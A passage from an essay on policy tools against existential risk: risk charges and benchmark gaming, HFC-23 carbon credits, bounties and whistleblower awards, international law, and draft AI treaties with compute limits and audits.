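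| Laboratory | Actual risk (per million) | Benchmark of 1.0 | Benchmark of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | Pays $24 billion | Pays $16 billion |
| B | 0.7 | Receives $24 billion | Receives $32 billion |
| C | 1.0 | Nothing | Receives $8 billion |

With the correct benchmark, A's charge covers B's payment. Any of the three can gain $8 billion by cutting its risk by 0.1, but it can gain just as much by persuading the regulator to raise its benchmark by 0.1.

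The temptation is greater if the regulator bases each laboratory's benchmark on its own record. If one year's record sets the benchmark for the next ten, a laboratory that adds 0.1 of risk in that year earns $80 billion. The regulator could avoid this by using records from before anyone had proposed the scheme, or by using the average of all similar laboratories. With 20 laboratories, one that raised its risk by 0.1 would raise the average by only 0.005. It would owe $8 billion for the extra risk and gain $0.4 billion from the higher benchmark.

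The scheme could also pay people for opening laboratories that add risk. The owner of a new laboratory with a risk of 0.7 would receive $24 billion, whereas under a plain charge she would owe $56 billion. New laboratories should therefore have a benchmark of zero.

France had a milder version of this problem with cars. In 2008 it began charging buyers of high-emission cars and paying buyers of low-emission ones. The economists Xavier D'Haultfœuille, Pauline Givord and Xavier Boutin estimated that the policy increased emissions in the short run, partly because people bought more cars.

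Few laboratories could pay $24 billion, so a workable scheme would need a much lower rate. At $80 million for each one-in-a-million of risk, A would pay $24 million, which could still persuade it to buy cheap safeguards. But no expert can measure a difference of 0.3 in a million, so the regulator would have to pay for things it could inspect, such as working filters. Climate regulators had serious problems when they paid factories to destroy a gas, even though their task was easier because they could weigh it.

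### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, warms the planet thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol created the Clean Development Mechanism, under which factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23. They sold the credits to polluters in rich countries, who could then emit more. A credit for a reduction that was not real therefore increased the world's emissions.

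Destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits. The smallest of the 12 projects that Munnings and colleagues studied was expected to earn 2.1 million credits a year, for about 180 tonnes of gas. At €10 per credit, that would bring in €21 million a year. The equipment to burn the gas cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run, or roughly $2 million a year over a seven-year crediting period. By July 2015, 19 projects had earned 540 million credits.

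To prevent abuse, the regulators had excluded new factories and capped each factory's credits using its highest recent output of refrigerant and its lowest recent rate of waste. But they announced the programme in 2003 and based the cap on records that ran through 2004, which gave managers time to produce more waste before the records closed. The legal scholar Michael Wara found evidence that factories had done so. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it.

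Munnings and colleagues agree that the rules rewarded waste, but argue that the regulators' caution roughly made up for it. The caps stayed fixed while experts expected production to grow, so factories also destroyed a lot of gas for which they earned nothing. The researchers conclude that, on average, the projects probably had little effect on net emissions. This result depends on how much gas the factories would have released without the programme, and forecasts for developing countries between 2002 and 2013 ranged from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes. According to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, the World Bank also defended the projects, pointing out that China made far more HCFC-22 than the credited factories did, so credits could not be driving demand.

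The evidence against a parallel scheme for industrialised countries is stronger. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined Russian factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride. At one factory, waste sulphur hexafluoride rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% once the factory could claim credits. Schneider estimated that the factories received 28 million to 33 million excess credits (Scientific American, *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*). The host country could approve projects and issue credits itself (Yeo, 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*). Safeguards against such abuse were later dropped at three of the four Russian factories, and the fourth never had any. A treaty on existential risk should not let governments certify their own laboratories'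 reductions if other countries are paying.

Ending the payments was also difficult, because the factories could release the gas if the money stopped. When regulators moved to tighten the rules, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, accused China of demanding a "climate ransom" (*China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases*). The European Union still banned the credits from its carbon market, starting in 2013. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* gives as one reason that the exceptional profits encouraged factories to keep making HCFC-22 at the highest level the rules allowed.

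NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* proposed covering only the factories' extra costs, which would have been cheaper. Governments eventually turned to regulation. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol obliges its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. But Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in 2020 that atmospheric measurements showed record emissions in 2018, although China and India had said they were destroying nearly all of their HFC-23.

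Other carbon credits show how hard it is to establish additionality. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,000 Indian wind farms and estimated that at least 52% of the approved credits went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway. Payments for protecting forests did worse. Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact* reports on 18 projects that expected to generate up to 89 million credits, of which researchers thought only 5.4 million would match real reductions.

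Paying for better equipment can increase total risk. VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025) describes Chinese manufacturers that forecast a 20% fall in emissions when they applied to sell credits, but whose emissions rose by 49% over four years. The paper attributes 70% of the rise to growing firms being more likely to take part, and 30% to firms using their more efficient equipment to expand. A laboratory could respond to a grant for better containment in the same way. If the grant halved the risk of each experiment and the laboratory ran three times as many, its total risk would rise by half.

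### Buying Russian weapons uranium

The United States had more success when it paid to remove a danger that already existed. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had huge stocks of highly enriched uranium and little money to guard them. In 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that the United States buy the uranium as fuel for power stations. The two governments signed an agreement in 1993. Over the next 20 years, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and shipped it to America. The fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of that time. The original price estimate was $12 billion, or $600,000 per warhead, and power companies paid for the fuel.

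The purchase avoided most of the trouble with HFC-23. The Soviet Union had already stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons, and enriching more would have been expensive and conspicuous, so Russia was unlikely to produce it just to sell it. American monitors could check the dilution at Russian plants, and the diluted uranium was useless for bombs unless someone enriched it again. Nobody had to estimate a probability, because the contract based payment on the quantity of uranium.

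Additionality is less certain, because Russia would have retired many of the warheads anyway under arms-control agreements. But it could have kept the uranium, and thieves might have stolen some. The effect on existential risk is also hard to judge, because in 2013 Russia still had more than 4,000 warheads, about the number used in the modelled war that cools the planet by 8°C.

A similar purchase would suit other dangerous materials that are scarce and hard to make. It would work badly for a virus, because a laboratory could sell its samples and grow more from a hidden vial. An AI company could likewise sell a dangerous model and keep a copy.

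### Prizes, payment after success and grants

Governments can also pay people to develop new safeguards, for example by offering a prize to whoever meets a goal set in advance. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude. The clockmaker John Harrison built a timepiece accurate enough, but spent years arguing with the judges over whether he had met the conditions. A modern prize might go to the first company to sell, below a given price, an air filter that removes a given share of viruses. Inspectors could test the filter without estimating its effect on the risk of extinction. But a prize only works if somebody can specify what the solution must do before anyone has found it.

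Payment after success, sometimes called retroactive funding, rewards work once it has proved useful. It allows for inventions that nobody anticipated, and investors may support an inventor early in return for part of the later payment. Its weakness is that inventors gain from good results and lose nothing from bad ones. Suppose a project is equally likely to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million or raise it by two in a million, so that on average it increases the risk. If each one-in-a-million reduction earns $80 billion, the project's backers can still expect $40 billion. If they also had to pay for increases at the same rate, they would expect to lose $40 billion and would probably not pursue the project.

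Success is also hard to recognise when the aim is for nothing to happen. If no pandemic occurs for 20 years, a disease-monitoring programme may have prevented one or may have made no difference. The payer could reward the programme for each outbreak it detected and contained, but would have to make sure that nobody had started the outbreak deliberately.

Grants pay for work before anyone knows the result. They suit researchers who cannot afford to wait for a prize, and subjects where success is hard to define. The payer bears the loss if the work fails, and must judge applicants by their plans and past work. Grants are well suited to natural risks, because nobody can create the danger in order to be paid. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. NASA announced in 2011 that astronomers had done so, and none of those found was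 on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries.

### Fine-insured bounties

People who report a danger can be easier to reward than people who reduce one, because a court can check whether their evidence proves an offence. Robin Hanson wants to use such rewards to enforce almost all criminal law. He describes his scheme in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. It would work as follows:

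1. Lawmakers set a fine and a bounty for each crime.
2. Everyone buys insurance that would pay their fines, up to at least a few million dollars. Each client agrees with the insurer how it may monitor her and what punishment she will face if a court convicts her.
3. A bounty hunter who suspects a crime gathers evidence at his own expense and brings the case to court.
4. If the court convicts, the insurer pays the fine to the state, and the state pays the hunter his bounty.
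5. The offender receives the punishment in her contract, which could be a higher premium, prison or, in Hanson's version, even death.

Going without insurance would be the only crime that needed an official punishment other than a fine. Hanson hopes that competition between bounty hunters would stop police officers from protecting one another, because any hunter could collect a bounty by exposing a corrupt officer. He would also let bounties rise over time, so that the state paid little for easy cases and more for hard ones.

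In an early adaptation of bounties to AI, posted on the forum LessWrong, the author imagined Arkansas imposing a $1,000 fine on anyone who tried to advance AI and giving the money to whoever turned them in. He expected insurers to charge more to people who bought a lot of AI chips. He also suggested, apparently without concern, that large bounties might lead people to bring outsiders into the state to claim the reward. A treaty would have to forbid claiming rewards this way, since allowing it would encourage kidnapping.

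Extinction Bounties extends the idea to other dangerous technologies. It proposes very large fines for acts such as training a new frontier AI model or trying to develop a superbug, bounties that people anywhere in the world can claim, and private liability insurance. The offender's money goes directly to the informant. The website's *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* argues that insurers would watch their clients closely and drop the reckless ones, which would alert bounty hunters. However, many legal systems refuse to enforce insurance against deliberate crimes, so legislators would have to make an exception.

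Bounties are attractive mainly because large secret projects need many people, any of whom could report the project and claim the reward. If each of 200 researchers has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten researchers it is less than 10%. The true chance may be lower, because a secret laboratory would hire loyal people and watch them. Bounties would also do little about a lone fanatic, who has no colleagues to report him, or about companies that already announce their work.

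Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* gives the example of a drug dealer who hears that the police will pay $100,000 for each conviction. He and his two couriers report themselves and everyone they know. They are fined too, but get their own fines back as bounties, and share $1.7 million. The website presents this as an advantage because it breaks up the gang. But the same scheme would also let a scientist start a forbidden project, recruit nine colleagues and then report them all for the money. Hanson's version is safer because people who turn themselves in would get smaller fines instead of bounties. The US False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government, has a further safeguard. A court can reduce the award of someone who planned the fraud, and anyone convicted for their part in it gets nothing.

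### Blackmail, false accusations and deterred research

Bounty hunters may earn more by keeping quiet. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the example of a secret AI laboratory that faces a $50 million fine, of which the hunter would receive $10 million. If the laboratory instead pays the hunter $15 million for silence, the hunter gains an extra $5 million and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any bribe between $10 million and $50 million leaves both better off and lets the dangerous work continue.

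Hanson discusses blackmail deals between bounty hunters and offenders in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks they would be hard to arrange, because another hunter might find the same evidence, and the blackmailer might be bluffing and recording the conversation to use in court. The blackmailer could also come back for more, so the offender would want to spread the payments over time. Where the fine is more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers.

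The ban has a serious drawback for existential risk. A hunter who learned that a client was about to commit a crime could no longer sell a warning to the client's insurer, so he might wait for the crime and then claim the bounty. Hanson accepts this because he expects insurers to notice most planned crimes themselves. But if the crime involves a deadly virus, missing even one warning could be catastrophic. A treaty could make early steps, such as buying the equipment, offences with their own bounties, so that hunters would not gain by waiting.

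Another solution is to set the bounty close to the fine, as Hanson recommended in *Expand Bounty Hunting* on Overcoming Bias. If the hunter in the example received $45 million, the laboratory could gain only $5 million by bribing him. But a bounty this large would also give him more reason to invent evidence or trick someone into committing the crime.

Extinction Bounties replies that false accusations are unprofitable because hunters are paid only after a conviction, but English history suggests that this is not enough. From the 1690s, the government paid £40 to anyone who secured a highway robber's conviction. In the 1750s, a London gang led by Stephen MacDaniel framed men for robbery to collect the rewards, and at least one innocent man was hanged. Hanson would make hunters pay for any harm they cause. Courts could also require evidence that hunters could not have made up, such as a laboratory's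 own records, and make them pay the costs of baseless cases.

Large bounties could also deter researchers from useful work, including safety research. Extinction Bounties accepts that this may be the biggest concern and calls for careful design. The best protection is a precise law, so bounties suit a list of prohibited acts far better than a general charge for added risk or a broadly worded crime like postericide.

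Engstrom (2014), in *Whither Whistleblowing?*, reaches a similar conclusion from American experience. He compares schemes that only pay for information with those that also let informants sue on the government's behalf. Private litigants tend to push a vague law further than the legislature intended, so for such laws he prefers schemes that only pay for information. For existential risk, a public agency would pay informants and decide whether to prosecute. This would give up some of the independence that Hanson wants, since the agency might protect a favoured company.

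### Whistleblower awards

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs the best-known scheme of this kind. Congress expanded it in 2010. An informant whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. She can remain anonymous if she has a lawyer, and can sue an employer that retaliates. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Its largest award, $279 million in 2023, reportedly went to someone who helped expose bribery by the telecoms company Ericsson.

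Such sums show that insiders will come forward, but not how many would have done so without the money. A comparison of industries by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales gives a better idea. In their study of frauds at large American companies, employees exposed 41% of those in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, and 14% elsewhere. The gap is large, though healthcare may differ in other ways.

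Rewards can also attract more tips than an agency can use. The SEC received 3,001 tips in 2012 and almost 25,000 in 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Engstrom points out that an agency with a fixed budget has to ignore some tips or spend less time on each. If it then misses more real offences, extra tips could weaken deterrence. An agency for existential risk would receive many sincere but mistaken warnings and need enough scientists to sort them quickly.

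Small rewards may even discourage people who would have reported for moral reasons. In a survey that Engstrom cites, people offered a small reward were less likely to report minor misconduct than people offered nothing. He thinks bounties work best for fraud, which harms many people slightly and causes little moral outrage. Existential risk also threatens a large, anonymous group, but employees may feel strongly about it and are in danger themselves. Many would probably report it without a bounty if they were protected from dismissal and lawsuits. A reward would matter more to someone who had to give up a highly paid career.

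Recent AI laws likewise protect whistleblowers but do not pay them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it does not require rewards. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide and let them seek reinstatement and back pay, but it would not offer a bounty.

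An employee of an AI company can already seek an SEC award if the company has misled investors about safety, but not just because its work is dangerous. Copying the SEC's percentages into the Californian law would achieve little, because the maximum penalty under that law is $1 million per violation. A 30% award would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may be less than an AI researcher earns in a year. A treaty could instead create a common fund that pays a fixed award once an independent panel has confirmed the danger. Informants would then be paid even if the company was bankrupt, and those who reported early enough to prevent an offence would receive no less than those who waited.

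## Getting states to accept and enforce the law

Governments would have to finance a common fund for informants, arrest people accused of endangering humanity and collect charges from their own companies. Since international law depends mostly on the consent of states, supporters of a law on existential risk have to show that states have already accepted a duty to control the danger, or persuade them to accept a new one.

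### The argument that states are already bound

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige every state to regulate AI, because it might cause human extinction. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues say a government must assess the danger, license and supervise developers, and prosecute those responsible if AI kills people. They leave others to work out what the regulations should contain.

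The same reasoning would apply to engineered viruses or any other existential risk that scientists disagree about. But lawyers dispute several of the claims about international law that it depends on.

Courts have hesitated to call precaution a general principle that binds every state. In 2006, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making it customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The tribunal went further in 2024 and held that states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gas emissions, but it was interpreting a treaty about the sea.

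The principle may also be limited to the environment, as the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007. Druzin and colleagues reply that treaties on chemicals and food safety already use it to protect human health, and that the Rio Declaration itself puts human beings at the centre. Even if Trouwborst is right, the principle would cover climate change and probably an engineered virus, but it would be harder to apply to AI.

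Another dispute is whether the principle obliges governments to act or only permits them to. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a government may base its health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A country that banned a dangerous AI system could use that ruling to defend itself against a trade complaint, but the ruling would not oblige other countries to ban it. The 2011 sea tribunal opinion supports an obligation, since it required states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues would also make developers prove their products are safe. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way in 2010, in Argentina's case against Uruguay over a pulp mill.

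Critics of the precautionary principle add that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal, and does not require the benefits to exceed the costs. They also point out that Cass Sunstein, the principle's most influential critic, accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. But a requirement to be cost-effective doesn't specify how much safety a government has to aim for, so one government could claim to comply by requiring a few cheap tests, and another by banning the technology.

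The argument from the right to life is stronger in one respect, because it does not depend on anyone having died. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says that states must act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can violate the right even if the threat never results in a death. The European Court of Human Rights has applied similar duties to dangerous activities, including operating a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes.

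Those hazards were familiar, however, and judges have been more cautious about distant ones. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas. The Committee was willing to consider a threat 10 to 15 years away, but in 2022 its majority found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It upheld the complaint on other grounds. A government accused of neglecting an existential risk could also argue that it still had time.

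Enforcement is the weakest part of the argument. Human rights law binds governments, not companies, so a laboratory would have no duty until its government imposed one. China has signed but never ratified the Covenant, and neither China nor the United States allows individuals to complain to the Committee. Druzin and colleagues think the right to life binds both countries anyway as customary law. Even if it does, no international court has general jurisdiction to hear the claim without their consent. The argument is more likely to succeed before national judges willing to enforce international duties, as the Dutch courts were in Urgenda.

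### Unlikely but disastrous harm

The International Law Commission's 2001 *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* fit existential risk better than the precautionary principle does. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote them for lawful activities that might cause significant physical harm in another country. Their definition of risk covers a high probability of significant harm and also "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

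Under this definition, the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. The standing test in the collider case and the ecocide panel's "substantial likelihood" do not adjust for the size of the harm in this way. The articles do not specify a minimum probability, but a regulator could use expected deaths as a guide. Suppose it treats a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people abroad, or 100 expected deaths, as a covered risk. To be consistent, it would also have to cover a one-in-80-million chance of killing eight billion people, which has the same expected toll.

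Under the International Law Commission's text, a state that hosts a covered activity must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It has to assess the danger and authorise the activity before it starts, notify the states likely to be harmed, and consult them about precautions. If a dispute lasts six months and the states cannot agree how to settle it, any of them can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. If a laboratory were working on a virus that could spread worldwide, its host state would have to warn every other country. The fact-finding commission could also examine the safety assessment before an accident, which no judge in the collider cases did.

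The harm has to follow from an activity's "physical consequences", a phrase meant to exclude the effects of economic policies. Harm from an escaped virus clearly qualifies. Harm from an AI system that shut down power stations might too, but a state could dispute whether any resulting deaths were a physical consequence of training the system.

The larger problem is that the articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's former rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them, and in 2015 the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* page still listed no treaty based on them. Part of their content binds states anyway, since the International Court of Justice applied a customary duty of due diligence in its 2025 climate opinion. But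 the right to a fact-finding commission would need a treaty. Turning the articles into one would be a modest reform, because governments have had the text for 25 years and could adopt it without accusing anyone of a crime. The treaty would also leave penalties to each country.

### Drafts of new treaties

The Regulatory Institute has drafted a Convention on Existential Risks that would cover every source of danger. *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, by the institute's founder, Kohler, calls for international mechanisms to prepare for threats to human existence. The institute's main argument for a general convention is that a new danger can appear faster than states can negotiate a treaty about it, so they should agree on the mechanisms beforehand. The Global Priorities Project illustrates the usual pace with a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, a fairly small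 change to the law of war, which took 12 years to come into force after it was first proposed in 1986.

The institute also wants the convention to cover places that no government controls. Gene editing does not need a large building, so someone could run a laboratory on a ship registered in a country that never inspects it. Existing treaties respect each state's control of its own territory, but the institute thinks states might accept more intrusive measures when human survival is at stake. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no inspectors, which suggests that they would not. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created inspectors, partly to protect commercial and military secrets.

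A general convention also has to be vague about the activities it restricts, because its drafters cannot know what the next danger will be. States could deal with this by agreeing on general duties first and then adding a detailed protocol for each technology, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

Two recent drafts show what the detail might look like for AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development could continue as long as it passed safety audits.

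| | If Anyone Builds It | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All work that materially advances towards AI capable of destroying humanity | General-purpose AI trained with more than a set amount of computing |
| Main duty | Ban training above 10²⁴ operations and move large groups of AI chips to declared sites | Submit models, security and management to audits |
| Verification | A new international agency monitors the chips and inspects the sites | An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits |
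| Response to danger | The agency can pause training, members deny chips to non-members, and "protective actions" are possible | The institutes can order a pause, which member states enforce |

The draft ban treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. As with a drunk-driving limit, an inspector only has to measure the computing used and does not have to prove that the training was dangerous. Smaller training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would need the agency's approval, which the developer would get automatically if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

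The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. At full speed, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. But the draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model, which the same chips could reach in 73 days. Real training runs at perhaps 40% of full speed, which would stretch this to six months. Someone with a small hidden group of chips could therefore break the lower limit, but could not easily build a large model from scratch.

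Experts disagree widely on where to set such a limit. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and, as Scholefield and colleagues report, set its threshold at 10²¹ operations. The campaign group PauseAI proposed 10²⁵, 10,000 times higher. Any fixed number also becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. *If Anyone Builds It* would let the agency's director change the limits immediately in an emergency, subject to a vote of its executive council within 30 days.

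The conditional treaty would let more useful work continue, but it relies on tests that cannot yet show whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that its evaluations cannot serve as certificates of safety. They also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer dangerous biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Auditors would often have to decide without clear evidence, so the treaty's effect would depend on whether developers had to prove safety or auditors had to prove danger. The first rule might amount to a ban on the most capable models, while under the second, auditors might hardly ever order a pause.

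Both drafts need the United States and China to join. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the conditional treaty, says so directly. That treaty leaves enforcement to the member states, so only the American government could stop an American company that refused to pause. The draft ban gives both countries permanent seats on the agency's 15-member executive council but no veto, so eight members could approve a surprise inspection of an American or Chinese data centre over its government's objection. Inspectors would need this power to be effective, and the two governments would probably resist it more than anything else in the draft.

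### The case against a new crime

In 2017, the Global Priorities Project objected to a new crime on practical grounds, because the Rome Statute is hard to amend and key states are outside the International Criminal Court. It did not say that the crime would be unjust, and it thought the crime might become possible if the General Assembly's members grew more supportive of decisive action.

Most later events have strengthened their view. The United States, China, Russia and India are still outside the Court. Burundi and the Philippines have left since the report appeared, and Hungary, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in 2025 that they would leave too. Kiribati, Armenia and Ukraine joined, but none is a leading developer of dangerous technology. The ecocide amendment is still pending after two years, and American sanctions now cover the whole Court.

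The Court can prosecute citizens of non-member states if they commit a crime on a member's territory. In 2018 its judges extended this to crimes that take place only partly there. They allowed an investigation of Myanmar, a non-member, for driving the Rohingya people into Bangladesh, a member. This helps much less with endangerment, because if a reckless experiment in a non-member state never harms anyone, the whole crime may take place inside the laboratory. A prosecutor could argue that the danger extended to every member state, but states would have to write that explicitly into a treaty.

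The Court also depends on governments to make arrests. In 2024 Mongolia, a member of the Court, hosted Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and did not arrest him despite the Court's warrant. Former leaders are more exposed to arrest. In March 2025 the Philippine government arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague, six years after he had taken the country out of the Court. A president who takes a reckless risk might therefore face trial after losing power, but that prospect would do little to deter one who expected to stay in power.

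The Global Priorities Project's objections apply mainly to the Rome Statute. A separate treaty could require each member to try or extradite anyone accused of endangering humanity, as the 1984 Convention against Torture does for suspected torturers. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to that convention, so they do not reject every treaty that creates international crimes. National parliaments could also pass their own laws first, as they have with ecocide.

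The Global Priorities Project's preferred approach for 2017 was to build support through a General Assembly resolution recognising the possibility of human extinction. It conceded that the resolution would probably have no noticeable direct effect, but negotiators could cite it later. It also warned that governments often cooperate only after a shared trauma, as when the Second World War led to stronger protection for civilians. For existential risk, cooperation that began only after such a trauma could come too late.

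### Nuclear deterrence

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a law against endangering humanity might make their leaders criminals. Nuclear deterrence means threatening to use these weapons so that nobody attacks.

The International Court of Justice came close to ruling on deterrence in 1996, when the General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges accepted that these weapons could destroy all civilisation. They found no treaty or custom that banned them completely, but held that using them would generally violate the law of war, which protects civilians and neutral countries. The Court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that part, and the president's casting vote settled it. Three of the seven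 opposing judges voted against it because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every case.

The Court also said that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. Applied to deterrence, this rule would make most plans for a large nuclear attack unlawful. But the judges said they did not intend to rule on the policy of deterrence, which many states had relied on for decades. They agreed unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude the negotiations. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, tried to enforce that duty against Britain, India and Pakistan. The Court dismissed the cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they began.

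Nuclear-armed states have consistently refused to accept rules that would condemn deterrence. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans threats to use them, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Of the nine, only Britain and France belong to the International Criminal Court, and when France ratified the Rome Statute it declared that the article on war crimes applied only to conventional weapons. In its guidance on the right to life, on which Druzin and colleagues rely, the Human Rights Committee also says that threatening to use nuclear weapons is incompatible with that right. The United States and other nuclear-armed states objected to this passage in the draft. If they accepted a duty to prevent extinction based on this guidance, they would almost certainly be asked about their own arsenals.

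Governments that defend deterrence would say that it lowers the risk by preventing wars. Whether they are right depends on how many wars there would have been without it, which nobody knows, so a court cannot settle the question by counting. Governments would disagree about a charge based on the net change in risk for the same reason.

Exempting all nuclear activity would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would leave out one of the gravest dangers. A narrower exemption could cover possession and deterrence but not avoidable accidents. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. A treaty could oblige states to keep a person in charge of any decision to launch and to share information about false alarms. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear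 weapons, so at least the first of these duties might be acceptable. An official who secretly removed human control could then face a charge without a court having to rule on deterrence.

### Why states complied with the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave countries an incentive to join by restricting trade with those that did not. From 1990, its members stopped importing the restricted chemicals from non-members, and they later banned imports of some products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the threat of these restrictions became more effective as membership grew, because each new member left outsiders with fewer places to sell.

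Suppose a country would lose $6 billion by paying for a safety programme alone, as in the earlier example of free-riding. If members would cut off trade worth $7 billion to it for refusing, it would do better to pay, even for the whole programme. But members also lose trade when they carry out the threat. A group that included most of the United States' trading partners might be able to pressure it this way, but two small countries could not.

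The Protocol also gave poorer countries an extra ten years to meet its limits, and a fund set up in 1990 paid the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to these terms. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Because it paid for replacing equipment, factories had less opportunity to inflate their claims than under the later scheme that rewarded them for destroying HFC-23.

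Members of the Montreal Protocol treated failure to comply mostly as a problem to solve. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, they restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more CFC-11, a banned chemical, than legal sources could explain. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there took action.

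The ozone treaty was easier to agree on than one on existential risk would be. Companies were developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and rich countries expected to avoid many skin cancers at a low cost. The United States would have gained from cutting its own use even if no other country had. The most capable AI has no obvious substitute, and a laboratory's experiments leave no trace in the atmosphere unless something escapes.

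Trade restrictions could work best for AI, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and officials can count them. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes using them much as the Montreal Protocol does, by supplying chips only to members. Trade restrictions would suit engineered viruses poorly, because a laboratory can make them with widely available equipment that hospitals and vaccine companies also need. Payments for inspected safeguards, such as better containment and trained staff, would suit those laboratories better.

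### Talks and voluntary promises in 2026

As of October 2026, diplomacy is well short of any of these drafts, and neither the United States nor China has promised to limit its companies. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). In its own statement, China calls the latter simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange is due by November.

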